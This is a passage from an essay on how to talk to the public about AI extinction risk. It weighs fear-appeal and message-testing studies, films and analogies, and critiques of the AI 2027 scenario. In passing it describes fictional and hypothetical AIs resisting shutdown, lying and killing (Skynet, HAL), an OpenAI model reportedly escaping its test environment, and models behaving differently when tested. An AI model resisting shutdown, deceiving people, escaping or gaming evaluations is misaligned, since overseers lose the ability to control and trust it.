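| 1 to 14 days later | 0.79 (5) | 0.02 (18) |
| More than 14 days later | 0.35 (14) | 0.46 (13) |

Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that these results did not support the theory, because the margins of error overlapped. That may be too harsh on it. In the same-day results, which cover by far the most samples, messages that mentioned death did about half as well. The margins run from 0.04 to 0.27 and from 0.25 to 0.44, so they barely overlap, and a direct comparison of the two averages suggests that chance would produce so large a gap only about 2% of the time:

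(0.34 − 0.16) / 0.076 ≈ 2.4 standard errors

This is only one of several comparisons in the table, and messages that mention death differ from the others in many ways, including their subject. Some of the later results are also based on very few samples. Still, mentioning death may weaken a message at first.

But the messages that mentioned death had a positive effect even on the same day, and nothing here suggests that most people are incapable of listening. If people do push the thought away at first and come back to it later, campaigners have reason to be patient rather than avoid the subject.

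Warnings of extinction could still affect people differently from warnings about smoking. People who think about their own death can console themselves that their children and their country will survive them, and extinction would remove that consolation. Experiments on smoking can't test whether this matters, but researchers could test it cheaply by giving people two versions of the same warning, one in which AI kills everyone and one in which people survive but permanently lose control. If the thought of death is what puts people off, the second version should be much more persuasive.

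Trippenbach and colleagues also have to explain why so many people campaigned against nuclear weapons, which threatened everyone with death. They answer that many campaigners remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, so the danger felt real to them. This explanation is reasonable, but it undermines the one about death. If people can face the possibility of mass death when they have seen something like it, then the problem with extinction messages is that they lack a familiar example, which the researchers count as a separate obstacle.

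### Misjudging growth

Trippenbach and colleagues also blame exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling. They cite experiments showing that the bias affects even highly educated people who know about it.

Suppose that an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. After six months it can do two-hour tasks. Someone who expects progress to continue in a straight line will add one hour every six months and predict 11-hour tasks after five years. The actual answer is:

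2¹⁰ = 1,024 hours

This is about half a year of full-time work. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people who make this mistake will dismiss a rapid takeover by AI as unrealistic.

The bias is real, but it probably explains less than they think. It leads people to misjudge where a known curve is going, while much of the disagreement about AI is about whether the curve will continue. A listener who expects a shortage of chips or data to halt progress may be wrong, but not because they misunderstand exponential growth. Most Americans also say that AI is developing too fast, which would be surprising if the public failed to notice its speed.

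A speaker can also counter the bias by working through the doublings aloud, as in the example above. In polls by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, an argument about speed was among those that most raised people's estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

The message test in which existential risk came last can't show whether death, growth or something else was responsible. Some respondents may have ranked extinction low because they thought it unlikely, and others because they thought signing a petition would do little to prevent it. The second group would be reacting much as Witte predicted.

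### Warnings about AI

Experiments on AI itself mostly show that people do change their views when they read something alarming.

In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University surveyed about 3,000 Americans about AI. Some first read a mock news article on its benefits, such as more accurate diagnoses and personal tutoring. Others read one of similar length on its risks, including mistakes, surveillance and students who never learn to write. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and their support for developing it by 0.67, and raised their support for federal regulation by 0.21. The article on benefits raised expectations by only 0.40 points and support for development by 0.24, and it did not reduce support for regulation. Alarm was therefore more persuasive,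 at least while people were taking the survey.

These effects may be slightly too large. The survey excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip, so the people who remained in the other two groups were probably more patient or interested than the control group. The alarming article was also about everyday harms. In an earlier experiment, a one-sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity" lowered support for developing AI only from 58% to 55%.

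In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used much longer texts, including some about catastrophe. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans online to answer questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. They excluded anyone who failed a reading test, which left 815 people. Of these, 97 read a "Doomsday" packet of published warnings, including one that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons."

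The researchers report their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favor of a change means the data are ten times more likely if views changed than if they did not. The Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change.

| What the Doomsday readers were asked about | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Whether AI is good or bad for society | 147,324 to 1 that views changed (for the worse) |
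| Whether safety testing works | 37 to 1 that views changed (less confidence) |
| Whether humans may lose control of AI | Inconclusive |
| Whether AI will replace human workers | 7 to 1 that views did *not* change |

The question about society was the same both times, so people clearly left with a darker view of AI. The result on safety testing is weaker than it looks, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after, always in the same order, and the later questions may themselves have prompted more doubt. The other groups answered the same questions and could have served as a comparison, but the analysis covers only the Doomsday readers.

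The most important row for campaigners is the inconclusive one on worry about losing control of AI. Participants had just read several pages about catastrophe, yet it is unclear whether they became more worried. With only 97 participants, the study could have missed a modest change.

The remaining 718 people read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of the versions used human-like wording, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other half used drier phrases, such as "the mechanisms behind them". Some critics of AI hype, including Seymour in Jacobin, worry that human-like wording makes people imagine a mind. Hou and colleagues measured 13 kinds of opinion and found evidence that the wording made little or no difference to 12 of them. The result for the other was unclear. Years of human-like wording might have more effect than one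 session, but a speaker who accidentally says that a model "wants" something has probably not done much damage.

The Doomsday readers did use more human-like language when they described a chatbot afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but its Bayes factor was only 2.7, and they call a Bayes factor of 2.9 weak.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal set of polls from 2024. Americans estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, then read one short argument and answered again. In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer, 20% went up and 15% went down. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from about 24%. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split between them at least as uneven as this one would occur roughly one time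 in 15, so even this small rise may be partly luck.

In the first round, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them, often after saying that they found the argument fairly compelling. Later rounds left out the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall. A split of 21 to seven would rarely happen by chance, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to rounds. An honest speaker who mentions objections may therefore leave some listeners less worried than before, which is not necessarily a failure, since some of the objections may be good. One reader suggested also answering each counterargument, so that people learn more instead of reacting to disagreement itself.

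The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners use it constantly. This is probably because, as readers noticed, the text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, and many respondents had already given a higher number. Those who trusted the experts should have lowered their estimates. The same statistic can alarm one listener and reassure another, so it is worth asking what people think before quoting it.

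### Asking people whether they have changed

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, got a far more encouraging result. He had 100 Americans spend about three minutes reading one of four short texts on catastrophic risk. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about these risks, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. He concluded that influencing the public is "highly tractable".

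But Wilson never asked how concerned people were before they read the text. He asked them afterwards how it had affected them, which made it easier to overstate the effect. People don't remember their earlier opinions very well, and they can guess what someone who has just handed them a warning about AI would like to hear. Twenty of the 100 were Wilson's own friends and family, whom he thanks for months of conversation about AI risk.

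There was no control group either, and the AI Impacts polls show why one is needed. Among the arguments that AI might threaten humanity, the researchers included a fake one, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the 11 arguments. If the researchers had also asked whether it made people more concerned, a fair number would presumably have said yes.

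When researchers ask for the same estimate before and after, most people's answers don't change, as in those polls and in the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares. Wilson's respondents may still have felt more concerned without thinking catastrophe any more likely. Few people in his pilot said the texts put them off. Of the texts he tested, a story about gradually losing control did best, but the differences were small enough to be chance.

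### Four different outcomes

These results seem to conflict largely because the researchers measured different things. Extinction is the least compelling message, yet warnings about AI change minds, and the public still hardly ranks AI among its main problems.

| Outcome | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between messages | Trippenbach and colleagues | Extinction came last of six themes on average |
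| Changing a belief | Georgia State researchers | An article on risks cut support for developing AI by 0.67 points out of seven |
| Changing a belief | Hou and colleagues | Darker view of AI's effect on society, unclear result on loss of control |
| Changing a belief | AI Impacts | Estimates of catastrophe rose by about 1.3 percentage points |
| Changing a belief | Kestin and Soares | Estimates rose by about six points, in a keen audience |
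| Changing a belief | Hoes and Gilardi | AI seemed slightly more capable of catastrophe |
| Describing one's own change | Wilson | 79% said they were more concerned |
| Ranking AI higher among the country's problems | None of these researchers | Unknown |
| Taking action | Battiston and colleagues | A warning about jobs had no clear effect on willingness to sign a petition |

One person could produce every result in the table. Suppose the bookkeeper reads a warning about extinction, and her estimate of the risk goes from 2% to 6%. If asked, she would say she has changed her mind. But she thinks she is much more likely to lose her job, so she still finds a message about jobs more compelling. If a pollster asks about the country's biggest problem, she mentions the cost of living. And she doesn't write to her representative, because she can't see what good one letter would do. Whether a campaigner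 would call the warning a success depends on whether they looked at her belief or her behavior.

Alarming messages usually affect what people think more than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, which reviews 54 articles, reports that frightening messages had more effect on people's attitudes and attention than on their intentions. Only one of the studies recorded whether people then got vaccinated. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get the vaccine than people who saw one without the fear appeal. Getting vaccinated is also a simpler thing to ask of people than joining a political campaign.

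So alarm does not generally make people stop listening or come to believe the opposite. The evidence that it gets them to do anything about AI is much weaker. Extinction messages may be a poor way to start a movement, as Trippenbach and colleagues argue, even if their explanation of why those messages fail is wrong.

### An experiment that could settle it

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to measure belief, ranking and action in the same people, and to compare alarm with the alternatives. They could randomly assign people to six groups:

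1. An unrelated article.
2. A warning about extinction.
3. The same warning with a specific remedy, and reasons to think it would work.
4. A warning about jobs.
5. The warning about jobs with a remedy of its own.
6. The warning about jobs, followed by the warning about extinction and its remedy.

If Witte is right, the third group should act more than the second. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, the sixth should do better than the third, and that comparison would be the first direct test of the strategy they recommend. Everyone would estimate the risk and rank AI among other national problems before and after. They would then get a chance to take a real action, such as contacting a representative through a link that records whether they did.

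Few people take that last step, so the experiment would have to be large. Only about 3% of people signed a petition in the study by Battiston and colleagues. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 3% to 4.5%, with the usual 5% threshold for significance, researchers would need this many people in each group:

2.8² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.045 × 0.955) / 0.015² ≈ 2,500

Six groups would total about 15,000 people. By comparison, 97 people read Hou and colleagues' Doomsday packet, so a 3% signing rate would have produced about three signatures.

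The researchers should also contact everyone again after a few months, because the effect on policy views that Battiston and colleagues found had disappeared by then.

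## Films, stories and analogies

Trippenbach and colleagues think people struggle with superintelligence partly because nobody has lived through anything like it. Speakers usually address this by drawing an analogy to something the listener already knows, such as a film, a war or the safety rules for cars. Sometimes the listener makes the comparison first, as Ron Theusch did when he told reporters about *The Terminator*.

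A comparison can make an idea clear without giving anyone a reason to believe it. The essay *unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes this complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is a story. Allegories do no harm if the argument holds without them, so a speaker should know whether a comparison explains a claim or replaces the evidence for it.

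### What films get right

In *The Terminator* and its first sequel, the American military puts a computer network called Skynet in charge of its defenses. Skynet becomes intelligent, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war. People who worry about superintelligence also expect a machine to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve any goal once it is off.

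But most viewers probably remember a metal skeleton with red eyes, which suggests that the danger comes from hatred and needs a robot body. A superintelligence could do enormous harm through computer networks, and through people it pays or deceives, without disliking anybody. Human-like wording about AI changed opinions very little in the experiment by Hou and colleagues, but a frightening image may make a stronger impression than wording does. In the films, people also fight the machines with guns and win.

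When someone brings up *The Terminator*, a speaker who thinks machines could escape human control and kill everyone can reply, "Losing control is realistic, but the robots aren't." That takes about five seconds to say and is more accurate than claiming the real danger is nothing like the film, which would mislead the audience about what the speaker believes.

*2001: A Space Odyssey* is right to show a dangerous AI that doesn't hate people. HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship, stays polite while it kills most of the crew. It lies to the astronauts, and it attacks them after reading their lips and learning that they may disconnect it. But HAL is a single machine, and the surviving astronaut shuts it down by removing its parts by hand. A program that has copied itself to thousands of computers would be much harder to stop.

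In *The Matrix*, machines keep people in a simulated world and use their bodies as a source of energy. The film shows how completely a more capable system could deceive people. Using people for energy makes no sense, because a human body consumes more energy than it could supply. The idea is also comforting, because it means the machines need people alive, whereas a real superintelligence might have no use for them.

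Films tend to make such mistakes because audiences want a villain they can see and a hero who has a chance. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun that most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly.

### Whether to mention them

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that films have given people a way to imagine losing control of a machine. But they worry that people also remember the heroes and killer robots, and so conclude that an AI takeover belongs with superhero villains rather than in a serious policy debate.

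This also gives skeptics an easy reply. A company spokesman can avoid discussing his product by telling a worried parent that she has watched too many films. The reply is illogical, since many people first heard of dangerous asteroids from a film, and asteroids are real. But it probably works quite well in conversation.

Films can help a cause. Trippenbach and colleagues list *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, among those that mobilized the public. Its viewers already knew that nuclear weapons existed, whereas viewers of *The Terminator*, released a year later, knew that nobody could build an AI like Skynet.

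Something similar may explain why participants in the Engagious focus groups in August 2026 began naming films and television shows, unprompted, after hearing how an OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment. They mentioned *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Someone also mentioned *Maximum Overdrive*, in which trucks and other machines come to life after the Earth passes through a comet's tail.

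The August script also admitted that the risks sound like science fiction and Hollywood. Engagious suggests that this gave people a familiar reference point. But the July script included neither the incident nor the admission, so either could have reminded people of films, or it may have taken both. To find out, Engagious would have needed separate sets of groups to hear only the incident, only the admission, both, or neither. The first person to say "Terminator" may also have prompted others to mention films.

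Engagious's finding suggests that an audience can think of films and still take the subject seriously, at least when it has just heard about a real event. A speaker who wants to mention a film should probably describe a real event first. The finding doesn't show that film references persuade anyone, because Engagious doesn't say whether the people who named films were more convinced than the others.

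### Bombs, factories and gorillas

Nuclear weapons are the most common comparison from history. They show that a technology can threaten everyone, including people in countries that don't have it, and that rival governments can still agree to limits. But a bomb does nothing until someone uses it, and it can't design a better bomb. It also has no everyday use, while millions of people would miss AI if it disappeared. Inspectors can look for uranium, but anyone with a copy of an AI model can make another, which is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares want inspectors to look for chips instead. AI has also never destroyed a city, as a nuclear bomb did in Hiroshima.

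The Industrial Revolution gives a better idea of how widely AI could change ordinary life. It affected people who never entered a factory, and it ruined some skilled workers even as society grew richer. But it took generations, and factories needed many people to run the machines. Listeners also know it turned out fairly well for their own generation, so they may assume AI will too.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) opens by predicting that superhuman AI will have a greater impact within a decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Marcus points out in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that this is a very big claim and that the opening simply asserts it. Speakers can use a historical comparison to show how much change they expect, but it doesn't explain why they expect it.

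Comparisons between species correct the main mistake that people take from *The Terminator*, which is to think that an AI must be malicious to be dangerous. The future of gorillas depends on humans, who are weaker but much more intelligent. Few people wish gorillas harm, but to get farmland and timber, people cut down the forests where gorillas live. The comparison shows how a superintelligence could destroy humanity while pursuing an unrelated goal.

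However, gorillas did not design humans, whereas people can still test early versions of a superintelligence, change its goals or decide not to build it. The comparison also encourages listeners to think of intelligence as a single scale, although AI systems can be very good at one task and very bad at another. And some listeners will think of their dog, which lives comfortably with a more intelligent species. An unpleasant reply to this comes from one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, in which humans are gone and the AI keeps creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves".

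Experts also use comparisons that assume what they are trying to prove. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI. One guest, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, compared keeping permanent control of a superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine. A known law of physics rules out perpetual motion, but nobody has found a law that rules out controlling AI, so a listener who accepts the comparison is assuming that permanent control is impossible. Yampolskiy also gives other reasons, such as that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs forever.

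Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks such fears are overstated, expected people to have AI assistants that block manipulative AIs, much as spam filters block junk mail. Spam filters let some messages through, which hardly matters with junk mail but would matter a great deal if one failure could be fatal. The two men disagree about whether a single failure could be that serious.

### Repairing an analogy

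The Center for AI Safety recommends everyday comparisons with cars and medicines. These have the advantage that listeners already think companies should have to show that such products are safe. Suppose a speaker says:

"Nobody would let a company sell a medicine it hadn't tested, so why do we let companies release AI?"

This is a good opening, but it breaks down in several places:

- AI companies do test their models before releasing them. The dispute is about whether the tests are good enough and who should judge the results.
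- A pill works the same way inside a trial and outside it. Some AI models can tell when someone is testing them, and may behave differently.
- A bad medicine mostly harms the people who take it. A powerful enough AI could harm people who never used it, and could escape during the test.
- Regulators know roughly what a drug trial should measure. Nobody knows yet what a superintelligence would have to do to show that it was safe.

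The speaker could instead say:

"We don't let a drug company decide on its own whether its medicine is safe, and I'd like the same rule for AI. But AI is harder to test than a drug, because some AI systems can tell when they're being tested. And testing an AI much smarter than us might itself be dangerous, so I'd want strong evidence that it's safe before anyone builds it, not just before anyone sells it."

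This version is about four times as long and much less catchy, but looking for the comparison's weak points changed what the speaker is asking for. The original supports testing before sale, which would be too late for an AI that could escape from the laboratory.

### Experiments with stories

A story lets people follow a risk step by step, which a single comparison can't do. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, tested whether stories help people think of harms for themselves. They asked 45 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, to list good and bad uses of an imagined health product, such as one that estimates a person's stress from a video of their face.

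The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first went straight to the task. The second read two short stories about the product beforehand, one in which it helps someone and one in which it does harm. The third spent about 15 minutes going through the stories in an online discussion led by AI characters, such as a medical expert and a research scientist, where they could ask questions and give opinions.

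The researchers then sorted the harms that people listed into 17 types. In the group without stories, just three types accounted for 79% of the answers: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy. To measure how evenly each group spread its answers, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that belong to type *i*. H is 0 if all the answers belong to one type and about 4.1 if they are spread evenly over all 17. Raising 2 to the power of H gives a more intuitive figure, the number of equally common types that would produce the same H.

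| Group | H | Equivalent number of types |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | 2.33 | 5 |
| Stories | 2.93 | 8 |
| Stories and discussion | 3.70 | 13 |

The differences were much larger than chance would explain. Some harms, including political ones, came up only in the discussion group. People in the story groups also thought of a wider range of benefits, so the stories did not simply make them gloomier.

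The discussion may have helped simply because participants repeated what they heard, as the AI characters had talked about the product's problems for 15 minutes. Two people sorted the harms by type and agreed only moderately. A wider range of harms also isn't necessarily more accurate, and someone can list 13 kinds of harm without thinking any of them is likely.

For superintelligence, the study mostly supports asking the audience questions. After a short story about an AI that people can't overrule, a speaker could ask who would notice first and who would suffer most. The study's participants could use what they knew about doctors and phone apps, but nobody has comparable experience of a superintelligence.

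In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) went further and made each participant the main character of a story. Participants answered questions about their lives, and a system of AI programs used the answers to write the opening. Participants then continued the story for six or seven minutes. When they paused, the system suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore.

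The researchers ran two experiments with American subjects. In the first, with 1,007 people, one group used the system to write about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, with 894 people, the equivalent group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Each experiment also had two comparison groups. One read a story on the same subject written by experts, and the other used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

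The table shows how much higher, in standard deviations, people scored after writing about the risk. "Closeness" means how relevant and easy to imagine the risk felt, and "support" combines several policy questions.

| Outcome and comparison group | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
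| Support, against the expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (possibly chance) | 0.67 |

Writing a story about their own lives reliably made a risk feel closer to participants, but it changed their policy views much more on satellites than on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years. Political ideology also explained more of people's views on it. The researchers did not deliberately vary how settled people's views were, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible.

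This makes it hard to predict the effects on people's opinions about superintelligence. AI is constantly in the news, which suggests the effects would be small, as they were for science funding. But many people have never considered what they would do if nobody could overrule an AI, and they may be as open to persuasion on that question as they were on satellites.

Participants' comments about their stories are at least as useful to a speaker as the averages. Many had not realized how much they relied on satellites until they imagined trying to pay for something. People may depend on AI in similarly hidden ways. A story about that dependence would give the bookkeeper much more to work with than one in which everyone dies at the start. She could imagine the morning when her firm's software stops paying a supplier, her boss can't find out why, and nobody remembers how to do it by hand.

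Details were risky, however. The 14-month wait was the second most praised element and also the second most criticized, because some people found it hard to believe. In the satellite experiment, 37% of the substantive complaints were about plausibility, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable." Other participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about policy.

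Early testers also objected when the system told them how they felt. The researchers then instructed it to describe only events and let people supply their own emotions, which is good advice for human speakers too.

People gave all these answers immediately after writing, and nobody checked whether they later did anything. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that the method could also make a false risk feel close. Someone could use it just as easily to frighten people about a harmless technology.

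### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to make superintelligence concrete. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, published it in April 2025. In the story, a company called OpenBrain builds a series of AIs that gradually take over its research. By September 2027, the company is running 300,000 copies of one called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. While the staff take a two-day weekend, each copy has the equivalent of 100 days to think. This is easier to picture than "smarter than Einstein", but it doesn't convey how much better the thinking might be.

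"AI 2027" has one ending in which companies and governments keep racing and a more hopeful one in which they slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, drawing on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They included concrete details because claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. Kokotajlo told Sun that details make a writer notice consequences. In one exercise, players had AIs invent a reliable lie detector. It allowed rival presidents to trust a treaty, but it also set off a coup when one of them tested his own officials.

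Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Vice President JD Vance says he read the scenario, according to *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The nonprofit also made a video about the scenario for roughly $160,000, including staff time. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million views, although the average viewer watched only 29% of it, or about ten minutes. Some commenters called it too speculative or alarmist. 80,000 Hours concedes that it has no good data on who watched or whether they did anything differently afterwards.

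The AI Futures Project did not expect a great political awakening about AI. It predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll, even after AIs had become expert hackers.

Critics object that so much detail makes the story feel more likely than it is. Marcus compares this to an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Adding "feminist" made the answer fit Linda better, even though it could only make the answer less likely to be true.

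A long scenario has the same problem at every step. Suppose that a story has eight steps, and that each has a 90% chance of happening if the previous ones do. The chance that all eight happen is:

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

A listener can reasonably find every step convincing and still be wrong to expect the ending. Marcus gave each of eight steps only a 5% chance and treated them as independent, which makes the whole story about a 1 in 26 billion event:

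0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

His calculation goes too far in the other direction. The steps aren't independent, because an AI that is excellent at research makes the next breakthrough more likely. Many different stories could also have the same ending. Kokotajlo agrees that the chance of exactly this scenario is "extremely small", but any detailed account of the next few years, even a boring one, has a tiny chance of being right in every detail. The listener needs to know the combined chance of all the stories that end badly, which can't be worked out from a single story.

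Even the most likely story can give the wrong date. In its reply to critics, the AI Futures Project uses the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest, each with a 30% chance. The most likely story leaves out all three. But if they are independent, the chance that none of them happens is only:

0.7³ ≈ 0.34

Most such shocks would slow AI down. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* therefore calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth", but concedes that adding any particular shock would make the story less likely. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but they thought there was a better than even chance that AGI would arrive later. Readers are unlikely to guess this from the title alone, and seven months later the team added a note to the website to explain it.

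Saffron Huang, a researcher quoted in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, has a related objection. She thinks a very specific story combined with impressive credentials creates an illusion, especially for people who haven't thought much about AI. Kokotajlo answers that people should read many scenarios. His group held a contest to encourage others to write some, but received only about 15 entries, most of them very poor.

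So far, events have stayed closer to the story than Marcus expected. He thought it underestimated the time left before general intelligence by years, if not decades. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but few others in this debate have made predictions specific enough to grade. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo still expects superintelligence in 2027. The researcher Ege Erdil, who debated him, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%.

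In *AI 2040*, the group's second large scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction. A reader of *AI 2027* might conclude that nobody can change the outcome, so a speaker who uses that story could follow it with part of *AI 2040*, or at least pause when the characters face a decision and ask the listener what the characters should have done.

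## When explaining becomes talking down

A speaker who asks listeners what the characters should have done assumes they may have a good answer. Much of the advice on explaining AI instead assumes that audiences can handle only a little information, or focuses on which slogan they respond to best. Listeners who came across this advice might feel insulted.

People who call such advice condescending may mean that the speaker assumes the audience is ignorant, hides their own views, manages people's feelings instead of answering their questions, or ranks people by how much they agree. A strategy can have one of these faults without the others.

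### What each complaint hits

Almost everyone in this debate assumes at some point that the public is ignorant. When Altman says that AI builders explained the benefits badly, he implies that people would like AI better if they heard a good explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues blame the public's poor grasp of exponential growth, and some critics of hype think the public has fallen for advertising. It is insulting to assume that people disagree because they don't know enough. The ignorance itself is real and nothing to be ashamed of, since nobody is born knowing how a company trains a language model.

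The complaint about hidden views applies to staged messages, such as Yudkowsky's mild first document or a campaign that starts with jobs to lead people to the topic of extinction. It also applies to companies that keep quiet about danger. Defenders answer that every explanation has to start somewhere, and a history teacher who begins in 1914 isn't hiding how the war ended. The Center for AI Safety says that good conversations about AI risk don't need "any sort of tactics", only honesty and curiosity. That claim is slightly at odds with the six-step guide it concludes, but the guide also warns against lecturing, and you can follow most of its steps while saying everything you believe.

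The complaint that speakers address feelings instead of questions applies mainly to reassurance. Someone who asks what will happen to their pension and hears that people will still swim in lakes has not been given an answer. Speakers who try to frighten people can make the same mistake. The defense of addressing feelings is that they affect what people can take in. A doctor who slows down for a scared patient is being kind, and becomes condescending only if she never gives the test result.

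Shock levels are the obvious example of ranking people. Yudkowsky defends the scale as a measure of what people can consider calmly, not of whether they are right. By that definition Gary Marcus, who discusses superintelligence without alarm and doesn't expect it soon, belongs at the top, but hardly anyone uses the scale that way. Speakers also rank people, less openly, when they attribute all disagreement to denial or a fear of death.

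Soares is blunt, so the complaint about hidden views hardly applies to him. But a blunt speaker can still talk down to people by treating the danger as obvious, as Buck Shlegeris pointed out.

### The deficit model and the sheep farmers

Researchers use the term "deficit model" for the assumption that people fear a technology because they lack knowledge about it, so information will remove the fear. Many British scientists took something like this for granted in the 1980s. In a 1985 report on the public understanding of science, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, told scientists they had a duty to explain their work.

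The sociologist Brian Wynne came to doubt the model after interviewing sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northwestern England. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium onto their hills. That June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and expected the ban to last about three weeks. Its scientists thought the soil would trap the caesium, as lowland clay does. But the hill soil was acid and peaty, so the grass kept taking up caesium and the sheep kept eating it. The government did not lift the last restrictions until 2012.

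The farmers also knew things the scientists had not thought to ask about. In one experiment, scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers said sheep accustomed to open hills would lose condition in a pen, which would spoil the results. According to Wynne, the scientists later abandoned the experiment without acknowledging the criticism. Many farmers also suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, and remembered how little the authorities had told them about the fire.

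In a 1992 article on the case, Wynne concluded that the farmers were judging the scientists by how they had behaved. The scientists had been confident, wrong, and uninterested in what farmers knew about farming, and explaining radioactivity to the farmers would not have fixed any of this.

But the farmers had spent their lives with sheep, and nobody has any experience with a superintelligence. The farmers also relied on scientists to measure the caesium, which they couldn't see. The bookkeeper from the family dinner knows far better than an AI researcher what would go wrong if her firm's software failed, but she has no special knowledge of whether a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off. A speaker can listen to her about her firm and still have something to teach her about superintelligence.

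### Genetically modified crops

The British argument over genetically modified (GM) crops raised the same doubts on a larger scale. In the late 1990s many scientists and companies blamed public hostility on ignorance. Researchers then ran 55 focus groups in Britain and four other European countries. Participants got some facts about genes wrong, but those mistakes did not explain their worries. They wanted to know why anyone needed GM food, who would profit from it and who would be responsible if something went wrong. British participants also remembered ministers insisting that beef was safe, before the government announced in 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from it.

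In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate on genetically modified crops called *GM Nation?*, with hundreds of public meetings and about 37,000 feedback forms. Most of the forms were hostile to GM, but people with strong views were the most likely to take part. So the organizers also recruited 77 people who had not been involved, in small groups that met twice, with two weeks between meetings to learn more. These people became more willing to accept that GM could have some benefits, such as in medicine and for poorer countries, but overall they grew more worried about its risks.

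Information sometimes has the effect the deficit model predicts. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes an experiment in which people became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after they learned about particular uses and discussed them. The experiment had a control group, so this wasn't just a general change in opinion over the same weeks.

The results are easier to reconcile if information helps mainly when it answers the question a person actually has. The error rate of a hospital's AI can reassure someone who fears it will misread X-rays, but it isn't useful to someone who fears the hospital will use it to get rid of nurses. This explanation is only a guess, since no experiment here compared the two kinds of question. Still, a speaker can easily find out what a person's question is before answering it.

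### The penalty for trying to persuade

Even a speaker who respects the audience may annoy people by wanting to change their minds. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when people sense a threat to their freedom, including the freedom to hold their own opinions, they try to restore it. He called this reactance. They may reject the message, think less of the speaker, or do the opposite of what the speaker wants. For example, someone who was considering the vegetarian option may order a steak after a lecture against eating meat.

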